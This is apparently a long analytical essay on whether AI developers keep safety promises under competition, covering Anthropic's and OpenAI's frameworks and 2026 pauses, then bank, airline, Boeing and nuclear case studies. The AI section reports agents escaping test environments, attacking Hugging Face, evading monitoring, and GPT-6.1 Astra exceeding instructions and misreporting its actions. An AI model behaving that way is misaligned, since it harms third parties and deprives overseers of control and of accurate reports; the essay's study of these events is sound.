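A law could impose the penalty. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its April 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic took in that much about every 18 minutes. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document, separate from its main safety policy, on how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said that the main policy includes practices that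 "go beyond current legal requirements", and the law presumably wouldn't stop it from dropping those.

Outside control gives the decision to people who don't share in the profit, so the profit matters less to them. Published tests make a broken promise easier to detect, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it. A firm could also deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke its word, but no leading developer is known to have done so.

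### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came close to a promise without exceptions. In the original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, ran others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed the tests in one area to show the required safety margin. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal, and it doubled the interval between tests to six months so that staff wouldn't rush them. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, it also narrowed its security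 standard to exclude more kinds of insider attack. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may well have been one, but a standard doesn't bind a company tightly if the company can edit it just before it applies.

By February 2026, Anthropic was close to triggering a further requirement in its policy. Once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, the company would have to make a case that it had dealt with the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

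Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause. The new version commits the company to publishing roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and reports that quantify the risk from its deployed models. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

One of the two main reasons Anthropic gave for dropping the pledge was the argument for a careful leader, that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic paused alone, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI.

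The other reason is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. If a declaration costs the firm 12 and the firm itself decides whether to make one, it can avoid the cost without openly breaking its word. Now that a declaration costs less, outsiders have more reason to believe Anthropic when it says that a model is still below a threshold, but they get less protection when a model is above one.

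Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he held Anthropic responsible for that. Critics replied that if the pledge had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have written the condition into it.

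If Anthropic knew it would break the promise, withdrawing it openly was better than letting people rely on it. But Anthropic withdrew it just as its models were approaching a threshold, when a binding promise would have started to matter. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". That clarification commits Anthropic to nothing, since every company has that freedom.

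### Exceptions for careless rivals

OpenAI put an exception for rivals into its policy in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards are.

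The exception applies if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements, but only if

- doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and it shares information to support that claim.

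Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's are at 90, and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards at 40. The third condition would let OpenAI go down to 41. If every developer had the same clause, they couldn't lower one another's safeguards without limit, because each could respond only to a less careful rival and would have to stay above that rival's level. But a single developer without such a rule could bring all the others down almost to its own level.

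The first condition is meant to prevent that, and how well it works depends on the kind of danger. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model, relaxing the safeguards on OpenAI's model adds little harm. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI to lose control of its own system. The clause covers both dangers. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. An internal group advises the company's leaders, who can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

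When OpenAI announced the framework, it summarized the exception as "we may adjust our requirements" and then listed the conditions. Fortune (2025) reports that critics focused on the summary. The Decoder adds that the framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, which gave people a reason to suspect the company's motives. In the exception's defense, a company with no such policy could lower its safeguards without telling anyone or keeping them stronger than its rivals' safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the exception in its public explanations of what it did with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

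Google DeepMind reserved more freedom for itself. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it warned that it might not adopt the framework's protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. That exception applies if other developers haven't made comparable promises, even if none of them has released anything dangerous.

### What developers held back in 2026

Developers paused work or held back products for safety reasons at least eight times in 2026.

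| Date | Reason | What the developer did | Likely commercial cost | Who gave the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos could find critical security flaws in widely used software | Anthropic withheld it from general release | Early sales of its strongest model | Anthropic |
| July to August | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run until August 28 | Later models and more computing power for monitoring | OpenAI |
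| August to September | OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra | It slowed development, delayed release and restricted access to some functions | Weeks of sales and some security customers | OpenAI and a White House official |
| August | Tests and training needed tighter security | Anthropic halted some evaluations and paused some training environments | Slower research | Anthropic |
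| September | Meta had safety and security concerns about a Muse model | Meta delayed it | A later launch | Meta's chief executive |
| September 20 to October 1 | An agent in training reached the internet | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | 11 days of research | OpenAI |
| September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions | OpenAI shelved its October release | An upgrade to ChatGPT and its coding product | OpenAI's head of safety systems |
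| By November | A recent model needed stronger security | Anthropic delayed the first stage of its training | A later model | Anthropic |

The delay of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test of a written rule. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, which would meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and continued the rest. Continuing that work complied with the rule to "halt further development" only if the new controls counted as the safeguards the rule required, and OpenAI itself decided whether they did. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18, 2026, it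 was still promising that update.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) provides some outside confirmation, as it quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached the threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time instead of doing its task, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". But Mint's *OpenAI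 pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. A developer's own tests can therefore be more reassuring than an outsider's, even when both parties are honest.

OpenAI's first training pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts and rewards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the pause as a shift of resources towards safety after a model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". One permanent expense is monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

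A month later, another agent escaped. It was supposed to work offline but found a way to reach a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, the company missed its target by roughly two hours.

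OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. The pause was useful, but outsiders have confirmed little of what it achieved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

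OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference. About two weeks earlier, the four biggest developers had endorsed putting safety before growth, even at a cost (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In this case, training had made the model more persistent with difficult tasks but also more inclined to go beyond what users had authorized. By November 18, OpenAI was calling the decision a delay,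 according to Inc. Russia.

### Sacrifice or good business?

In Gan's model of the takeoff, a firm that delays alone for a month loses about 2.75% of its expected payoff. By that rough measure, the two-week training pause would have reduced OpenAI's expected payoff by about 1.3% and the 11-day training pause by about 1%. Both figures are probably too high even on the model's assumptions, because OpenAI stopped only part of its research and Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer.

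OpenAI arguably gave up commercial advantage that it could have kept. It held Astra back for weeks under a rule that no law required it to follow, even though Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest training run on hold well after the two-week pause, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had seen it fail. It also published embarrassing details about how its agents had escaped, which a company that wanted only to look careful would probably have withheld.

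But a company that cared only about profit might have done much the same. OpenAI's agents had broken into another business, and the company has since told more than 100 organizations about incidents of unauthorized activity. Any firm in that position would fear lawsuits and new regulation, and would want to prevent more break-ins. Both training pauses followed an escape, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI would stop before anything had gone wrong. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were also ordinary product defects. Few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and OpenAI could still sell them the previous version.

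The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra are harder to explain by customers' wishes. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Most of the people the safeguards protect are potential hacking victims who are not OpenAI's customers. Fear of liability could still explain the restrictions, since a victim might sue the developer of the model the hacker used.

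A list of pauses also omits the times when a developer should have paused and didn't. Suppose safety staff at one company recommend four delays and managers accept three, while staff at another recommend twelve and managers also accept three. Both companies can announce three delays, although one followed the advice 75% of the time and the other 25%. A third company with safeguards so good that nobody needs to recommend a delay would look the least careful. The list also leaves out dangerous releases that happened to cause no trouble and safe ones that a developer was right not to delay.

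Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Business Today's *Stop training new models* adds that some employees think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Some fear that executives will put commercial interests first.

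Both companies replied that safety already affects their plans. OpenAI said it had added requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back a model even at a commercial cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe. Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so their views may not be typical, but they have seen the unreleased models. Outsiders can't yet check either side's account.

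### Who can make a developer stop?

If managers can't be relied on to keep a promise, a company can give someone else the power to stop them. OpenAI's nonprofit board had that power over the company's commercial arm. In November 2023, the board dismissed OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had not publicly accused him of any particular safety failure, so the episode didn't directly test safety against profit. But it showed that legal control gives a board little power if staff can take the company's work elsewhere when the board uses it.

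When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a release. These are stronger commitments than the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI can't rewrite them alone. However, the two boards had nearly the same members at the time of the reorganization. OpenAI also didn't mention the committee when it explained its August training pause and its decisions on GPT-6 Astra, so those explanations don't show how the committee uses its power.

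Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to eventually elect a majority of the board. It also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. These rights help the trustees learn about dangers but don't let them veto a release.

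Anthropic's stock market listing could strengthen or weaken these arrangements. The money it raised should help it survive a pause, but shareholders may press it not to pause. Shareholders can also sue a listed company that misleads them about its safety practices. This makes it legally riskier to break a published promise secretly, but not to withdraw one openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer vague promises to precise ones.

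A stock market listing also makes it easier to enforce Anthropic's duty to balance profit against its public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in an unlisted benefit corporation need 2% of the shares to sue over this duty, which would be $20 billion worth in a company valued at $1 trillion. In a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough. But only shareholders can sue, which excludes the people outside the company who would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

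## Were firms with more market power safer in other industries?

AI developers have faced choices like these for only a few years, which is too short a time to tell whether a dominant firm is safer than one under pressure. Older industries have longer records against which to test the claim that a firm with secure profits takes fewer risks because it has more to lose. Klein and Leffler use the same reasoning when they expect a firm with high margins to protect its reputation.

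### What a bank stands to lose

Economists have tested the claim most thoroughly on banks. A bank needs a charter, a license to take deposits. If the law keeps competitors out, the bank can earn extra profits by paying savers less and charging borrowers more. The present value of those profits is the bank's *charter value*, which it loses if it fails and regulators close it.

US banks also had a reason to gamble. The government insured their deposits and charged every bank the same rate, so risky banks paid no more for insurance and insured savers had no reason to avoid them. Yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years, until major problems appeared in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) proposed that valuable charters had kept banks careful until competition reduced the charters' value, and that banks then bought riskier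 assets and held less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

Keeley measured a bank's charter value as the market value of its shares plus its liabilities, divided by the book value of its assets. According to *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006), he found that this ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partially by the mid-1980s. The ratio tended to fall when states relaxed their limits on branches, which let banks enter one another's local markets.

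He then found that among 85 large bank holding companies between 1971 and 1986, those with higher ratios held more capital relative to their assets. Among 77 of them between 1984 and 1986, those with higher ratios also paid less interest on large certificates of deposit. Deposit insurance covered only the first $100,000, so large investors demanded higher interest from banks they thought might fail. Both results were highly statistically significant.

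The first result is partly automatic, because Keeley valued capital at market prices. If a bank has assets of 100, liabilities of 94 and shares worth 6, its charter ratio is 1.00 and its capital is 6% of its assets. If the share price rises by half, the charter ratio becomes 1.03 and capital rises to 8.7%, even though the bank itself hasn't changed anything. The interest rates are better evidence, but a well-run bank would have both a high share price and cheap funding whether or not it had market power.

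### How competition for deposits encourages gambling

In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000), Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz turned Keeley's idea into a model of a bank that considers its future profits. When more banks compete for savings, they bid up the interest on deposits. This reduces each bank's future profits, so a bank has less to lose if it gambles and fails.

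In an example with invented numbers, a bank holds deposits of 100. Prudent loans earn 8% a year. Risky loans have a 90% chance of earning 12% and a 10% chance of losing half the money. If they lose it, the bank closes and the insurer repays the savers. The risky loans earn only 5.8% on average, so they are worse for society. The bank values next year's profit at 90% of this year's.

| Interest paid to savers | Extra expected profit from gambling for a year | Value of future profits | Expected loss from a 10% chance of closing | Bank's choice |
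|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.1 | 45 | 4.5 | Prudent loans |
| 6% | 3.4 | 18 | 1.8 | Gamble |

Between the two rows, the future profits that the bank would lose shrink by more than half, while its temptation to gamble barely changes. The bank starts to gamble once it has to pay savers more than 4.4%.

Regulators usually respond by requiring banks to hold more capital, so that owners lose their own money if the bank fails. But capital costs a bank more than deposits do, so a stricter requirement also reduces its future profits, and with them its incentive to avoid failure. Hellmann and colleagues show that regulators can do better by also limiting deposit interest, which raises future profits. The limit also prevents a bank that plans to gamble from offering a higher rate to draw savers away from prudent rivals. The United States had such limits from the 1930s until 1986, and savers earned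 less because of them.

### When market power makes borrowers reckless

In these models, the bank chooses how much risk to take, but in practice its borrowers choose much of it. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) showed that borrowers' choices can reverse the result. If few banks compete, they charge more for loans. Borrowers then keep less of the profit from a safe project, so some choose a riskier one with a bigger payoff. More borrowers default, which causes more banks to fail.

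Suppose a borrower with no money of its own can use a loan of 100 to fund one of two projects. The safe project has a 95% chance of earning 16, while the risky one has an 80% chance of earning 18. If the project fails, the borrower owes nothing.

| Interest on the loan | Expected profit from the safe project | Expected profit from the risky project | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.4 | 11.2 | 5% |
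| 8% | 7.6 | 8.0 | 20% |

The bank that charges 8% therefore has four times as many defaults, although it hasn't chosen to gamble.

De Nicolo and Boyd (2003), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, an earlier version of the work, argued that the older theory had led regulators and central bankers to encourage anti-competitive mergers when banks were unstable. If the borrowers' response is strong enough, those mergers made the instability worse.

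Lower interest rates mean fewer defaults, but they also reduce what the bank earns from loans that borrowers repay, and that income covers the losses on the rest. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) pointed out that Boyd and de Nicoló had left out this second effect. In the example below, savers receive 2% and the bank loses half of any loan that defaults. The average default rates are invented.

| Interest on loans | Average share of loans that default | Share at which the bank starts to lose money | Safety margin |
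|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 14% | 16.1% | 2.1 points |
| 8% | 5% | 10.3% | 5.3 points |
| 4% | 3% | 3.7% | 0.7 points |

The bank is safest in the middle row. At 12%, its borrowers are reckless, and at 4% it earns too little to survive a slightly bad year. Martinez-Miera and Repullo found that the risk of failure generally follows this U shape, first falling and then rising as competitors enter a market that began as a monopoly.

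### What happened to real banks

Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, tested the rival theories on about 2,500 US banks in 2003 and on banks in 134 non-industrialized countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets were more profitable and more likely to fail. This is evidence against the charter-value theory, which predicts that higher profits make banks more careful. But the paper was a preliminary draft, and concentration is an imperfect measure of market power, since three banks in one town may compete fiercely.

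Some later US evidence supports Keeley. *Bank Risk Taking* finds that banks with more power over their depositors hold fewer risky assets relative to their capital. The difference is about 7% for a typical (one standard deviation) gap in market power. It shrank substantially after 2009, when interest rates fell to almost zero and no bank could profit much by paying savers less than the market rate. This is more convincing than a simple comparison between banks, because the difference shrank when market power became less valuable.

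Removing barriers to competition didn't always have the effect that Keeley's theory suggests. Furlong and Kwan cite research by Jayaratne and Strahan, who found that banks' loan losses fell after states allowed statewide branches, apparently because efficient banks took business from inefficient ones. Keeley had found that such reforms reduced charter values, but greater competence may have made up for any caution that banks lost.

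Bank size wasn't clearly linked to safety either. Between 1971 and 1994, 17% of US banks with more than $1 billion in assets failed or needed government support, compared with 12% of smaller banks (Boyd and Graham, 1996). Canada had a few large banks and far fewer failures than the United States from 1920 to 1980, but Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (1995) found almost no evidence that Canadian banks earned monopoly profits. Much of their stability must therefore have come from something other than fear of losing those profits.

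The theory also fit the 2008 financial crisis poorly. More than half of listed US bank holding companies had negative charter values in mid-1990, when many banks were failing. Furlong and Kwan found that virtually all had positive ones by the end of 2003, but five years later several of the largest needed a government rescue. High share prices had partly reflected a good economy, and banks don't expect to lose their charters if they expect to be rescued.

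In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2016), Zigraiova and Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little relationship overall between competition and stability. The results depended heavily on how researchers measured both. *Competition Stability in Modern Banking* (2018), a review written after the crisis, still connects competition with excessive risk-taking and misconduct. The evidence suggests that market power sometimes makes banks safer, but not reliably enough to justify protecting it on safety grounds.

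AI developers resemble banks in that outsiders bear most of the loss from a large failure. The argument that higher loan rates push borrowers to take more risk has no obvious equivalent in AI, because a customer who pays more for a model doesn't usually have a reason to use it more dangerously. That removes one objection to the claim that secure profits make a developer careful. But supervisors can close a bank, and an AI developer has no charter to lose. A government might even rescue a dominant developer if much of the economy relied on its models.

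Banks and AI developers also have to protect their future profits in different ways. A bank with a valuable charter could usually keep it by continuing to do the same business. Much of a frontier developer's market value depends on investors expecting it to build the next, more powerful generation of models. The developer may think it can protect this value only by moving fast, so a high share price could encourage the kind of risk-taking that charter value was supposed to prevent.

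### Poor airlines and safe ones

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the finances and safety records of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, particularly if they were among the smaller of the 35.

This only partly supports the claim. A profitable airline has more to lose from a crash, but it also has more money for maintenance and training. An airline running out of cash may want to be careful but be unable to afford it. If that explains the pattern, a firm needs to be solvent to be safe but doesn't need to be dominant. The weaker relationship among larger airlines fits this explanation, since they could more easily borrow to get through a bad year.

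The United States stopped regulating airline fares and routes in 1978. New airlines entered, prices fell, and several established carriers later went bankrupt, but accident rates continued their long decline. The government had kept its safety rules and inspectors, so the episode shows that competition can increase without making flying more dangerous if someone enforces a minimum standard.

Borenstein and Zimmerman found in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988) that an airline's shareholders lost money after a serious accident, but far less than the accident cost society. Passengers hardly changed their bookings in response to accidents before 1978, and there was only weak evidence that they did afterwards.

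Some AI developers lose money, as many airlines do, and could be tempted to cut safety spending when funding is short. But Rose could compare airlines' safety because they had enough accidents over thirty years and investigators recorded each one. Researchers could do something similar with everyday AI failures if developers reported them consistently, but not with catastrophes.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

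Boeing and Airbus make almost all large passenger jets, and each has years of unfilled orders. Boeing has a great deal to lose from an unsafe aircraft, but two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) traces the Boeing 737 MAX's faults partly to competition with Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus began to offer the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with more efficient engines. The following summer, American Airlines, which had bought from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft but decided to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because that was quicker.

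The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It was also determined to spare airlines the cost of retraining 737 pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if such training turned out to be necessary. The committee found several decisions that served the schedule or this promise at the expense of safety:

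- MCAS could activate on the reading of a single sensor, so one faulty part could force the plane's nose down.
- Boeing persuaded the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.
- In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers.

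Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) also blamed the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. It found errors by the airline's mechanics and crew as well, so competition with Airbus wasn't the only cause.

The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion and kept the plane out of service in the United States for 20 months. Boeing's managers would hardly have taken the risk if they had expected this. They could see that another large customer might go to Airbus, but they seem to have treated a crash as a remote possibility. A company with a lot to lose is careful only about dangers its managers believe are real, and pressure to meet a deadline gives them a reason to dismiss those dangers.

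The Boeing case fits Polborn's result that the pressure to cut safety can be greatest when there are two equally strong firms. But it can't confirm the result, because Airbus was in the same duopoly and had no comparable disaster. We also don't know whether Boeing would have behaved better with four rivals or with none.

Like Boeing, leading AI developers have few close rivals, their customers can switch, and their own staff carry out most safety tests. The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's employees. But an air crash is obvious, and flight recorders helped investigators find the cause within weeks. Governments then grounded every 737 MAX in the world. If an AI model causes harm, outsiders may not know which model was responsible, and nobody can recall a model whose parameters people have already downloaded.

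Even an established regulator with good evidence can act too late. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. The FAA warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened three months after the estimate.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

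In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but it turned the public against nuclear power and threatened every company that owned a reactor. By the end of the year, the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. The title of Rees's (1994) history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the danger that an accident at one company's plant posed to all the others.

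INPO sends each plant teams that include experienced staff from other companies. The teams compare the plant's work with the industry's best and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the other companies' chief executives, so a poor performer is embarrassed in front of the people whose businesses it endangers. A mutual insurer owned by the industry also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

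Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to change management, and top executives left. In Rees's account, INPO's influence depended on a regulator with the power to close plants, which INPO lacked.

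Market power contributed to this arrangement. The companies were mostly local monopolies with state-regulated prices. They could pass many safety costs on to customers, and they lost no business by explaining their mistakes to one another. However, a shared threat made them act, not simply the value of each company's own monopoly, which they had also had before Three Mile Island.

AI developers share some of that threat, since a disaster at one could discredit them all. Their promise to admit embedded evaluators is a step towards mutual inspection. But the developers compete directly for customers, and one that describes a failure in detail may show its rivals how its newest model works. They also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant that its peers had failed to change.

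### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

Starting in 1999, US utilities sold nearly half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would spend less on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that weren't. This design removes the effect of anything that improved all reactors equally, such as better equipment. For example, if yearly incidents fell from 4 to 2 at the reactors that were sold and from 4 to 3 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be one fewer incident per year.

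She examined fires, workers' exposure to radiation, serious rule violations and events that could lead to an accident. None of these measures got worse after the sales, and some improved.

This contradicts the simple claim that competition makes firms careless. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so careful maintenance that prevents unplanned shutdowns increases both safety and profit. Under price regulation, a utility could still recover much of its costs during a shutdown, but a company that depends on market prices loses money every day its reactor is offline. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that reactors' operating performance rose by about 10% after these changes, mainly because shutdowns became shorter.

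The sales don't isolate the effect of competition, though, because many reactors went to companies that already ran several others and could share what they had learned. Government inspectors also remained at every plant.

The result is encouraging for the everyday reliability of AI systems. It is much weaker evidence about safety in a race between AI developers, because electricity is the same whoever produces it and a power company gains no advantage by being first.

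Hausman's data also couldn't reveal a change in the risk of a meltdown. Suppose the sales had raised this risk tenfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 per reactor each year. Fifty reactors would still have had about a 60% chance of running for ten years without a meltdown. The AI industry has fewer firms and a shorter history, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence that competition hasn't made one more likely.

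## When have safety claims protected a firm's market position?

Minimum standards probably helped keep American airlines and nuclear plants safe as competition increased. But a standard also changes who can compete, and a dominant firm can profit from a standard even if it has to meet that standard too.

### How a costly rule can pay

A firm can gain by making its rivals' business more expensive. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive rivals out. Predatory pricing loses money at once and may never earn it back, but raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if every rival survives, because the rivals produce less and the price goes up. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

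Suppose a large firm makes 1,000 units for 5 each and sells them for 10, while many small firms together sell another 250 units. A new safety rule requires a test of every batch, which adds 0.20 to the large firm's cost per unit and 1.00 to the small firms', because their batches are smaller. Suppose also that a price increase of 1 reduces total demand by 100 units and raises the small firms' output by 100. If the large firm keeps selling 1,000 units, the price settles at 10.50.

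| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm's profit | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Small firms' sales | 250 | 200 |
| Small firms' combined profit, before fixed costs | 313 | 200 |

The large firm gains because the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does, the condition Salop and Scheffman derive. It would lose if the rule added more than 0.50 to that cost.

Buyers lose about 613, so the rule's net cost is about 425. If it prevents accidents that would have cost more than that, society is better off with the rule, even if the large firm lobbied for it only to hurt its competitors.

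### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how such rules win support. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle reviewed proposed regulations and expected companies to welcome his efforts to make the rules cheaper, but some companies feared he would eliminate costly rules. The title refers to two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition.

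Yandle later concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it, according to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*. If he is right, most durable safety rules have a bootlegger behind them, so finding one is little help in judging whether a rule is good. Nor does a firm's sincerity establish whether the danger it warns of is real or whether the rule it backs does more good than harm.

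### AT&T and the devices it kept out

For decades, AT&T ran the US long-distance telephone network and most local service. It also had a monopoly on telephones, because it cut off customers who attached anyone else's equipment. It said outside devices could damage the network or spoil calls.

One such device was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. Its maker, which had sold it since 1921, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1948. AT&T argued that anyone in the country might receive a bad call from a Hush-A-Phone user, according to History of Computer Communications. The FCC took seven years to rule for AT&T, finding no physical harm to the network but holding that the muffled sound made the service worse.

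In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit appeals court overturned the decision. It pointed out that callers could muffle their voices just as much by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T allowed, and that this would affect nobody outside the conversation. It held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

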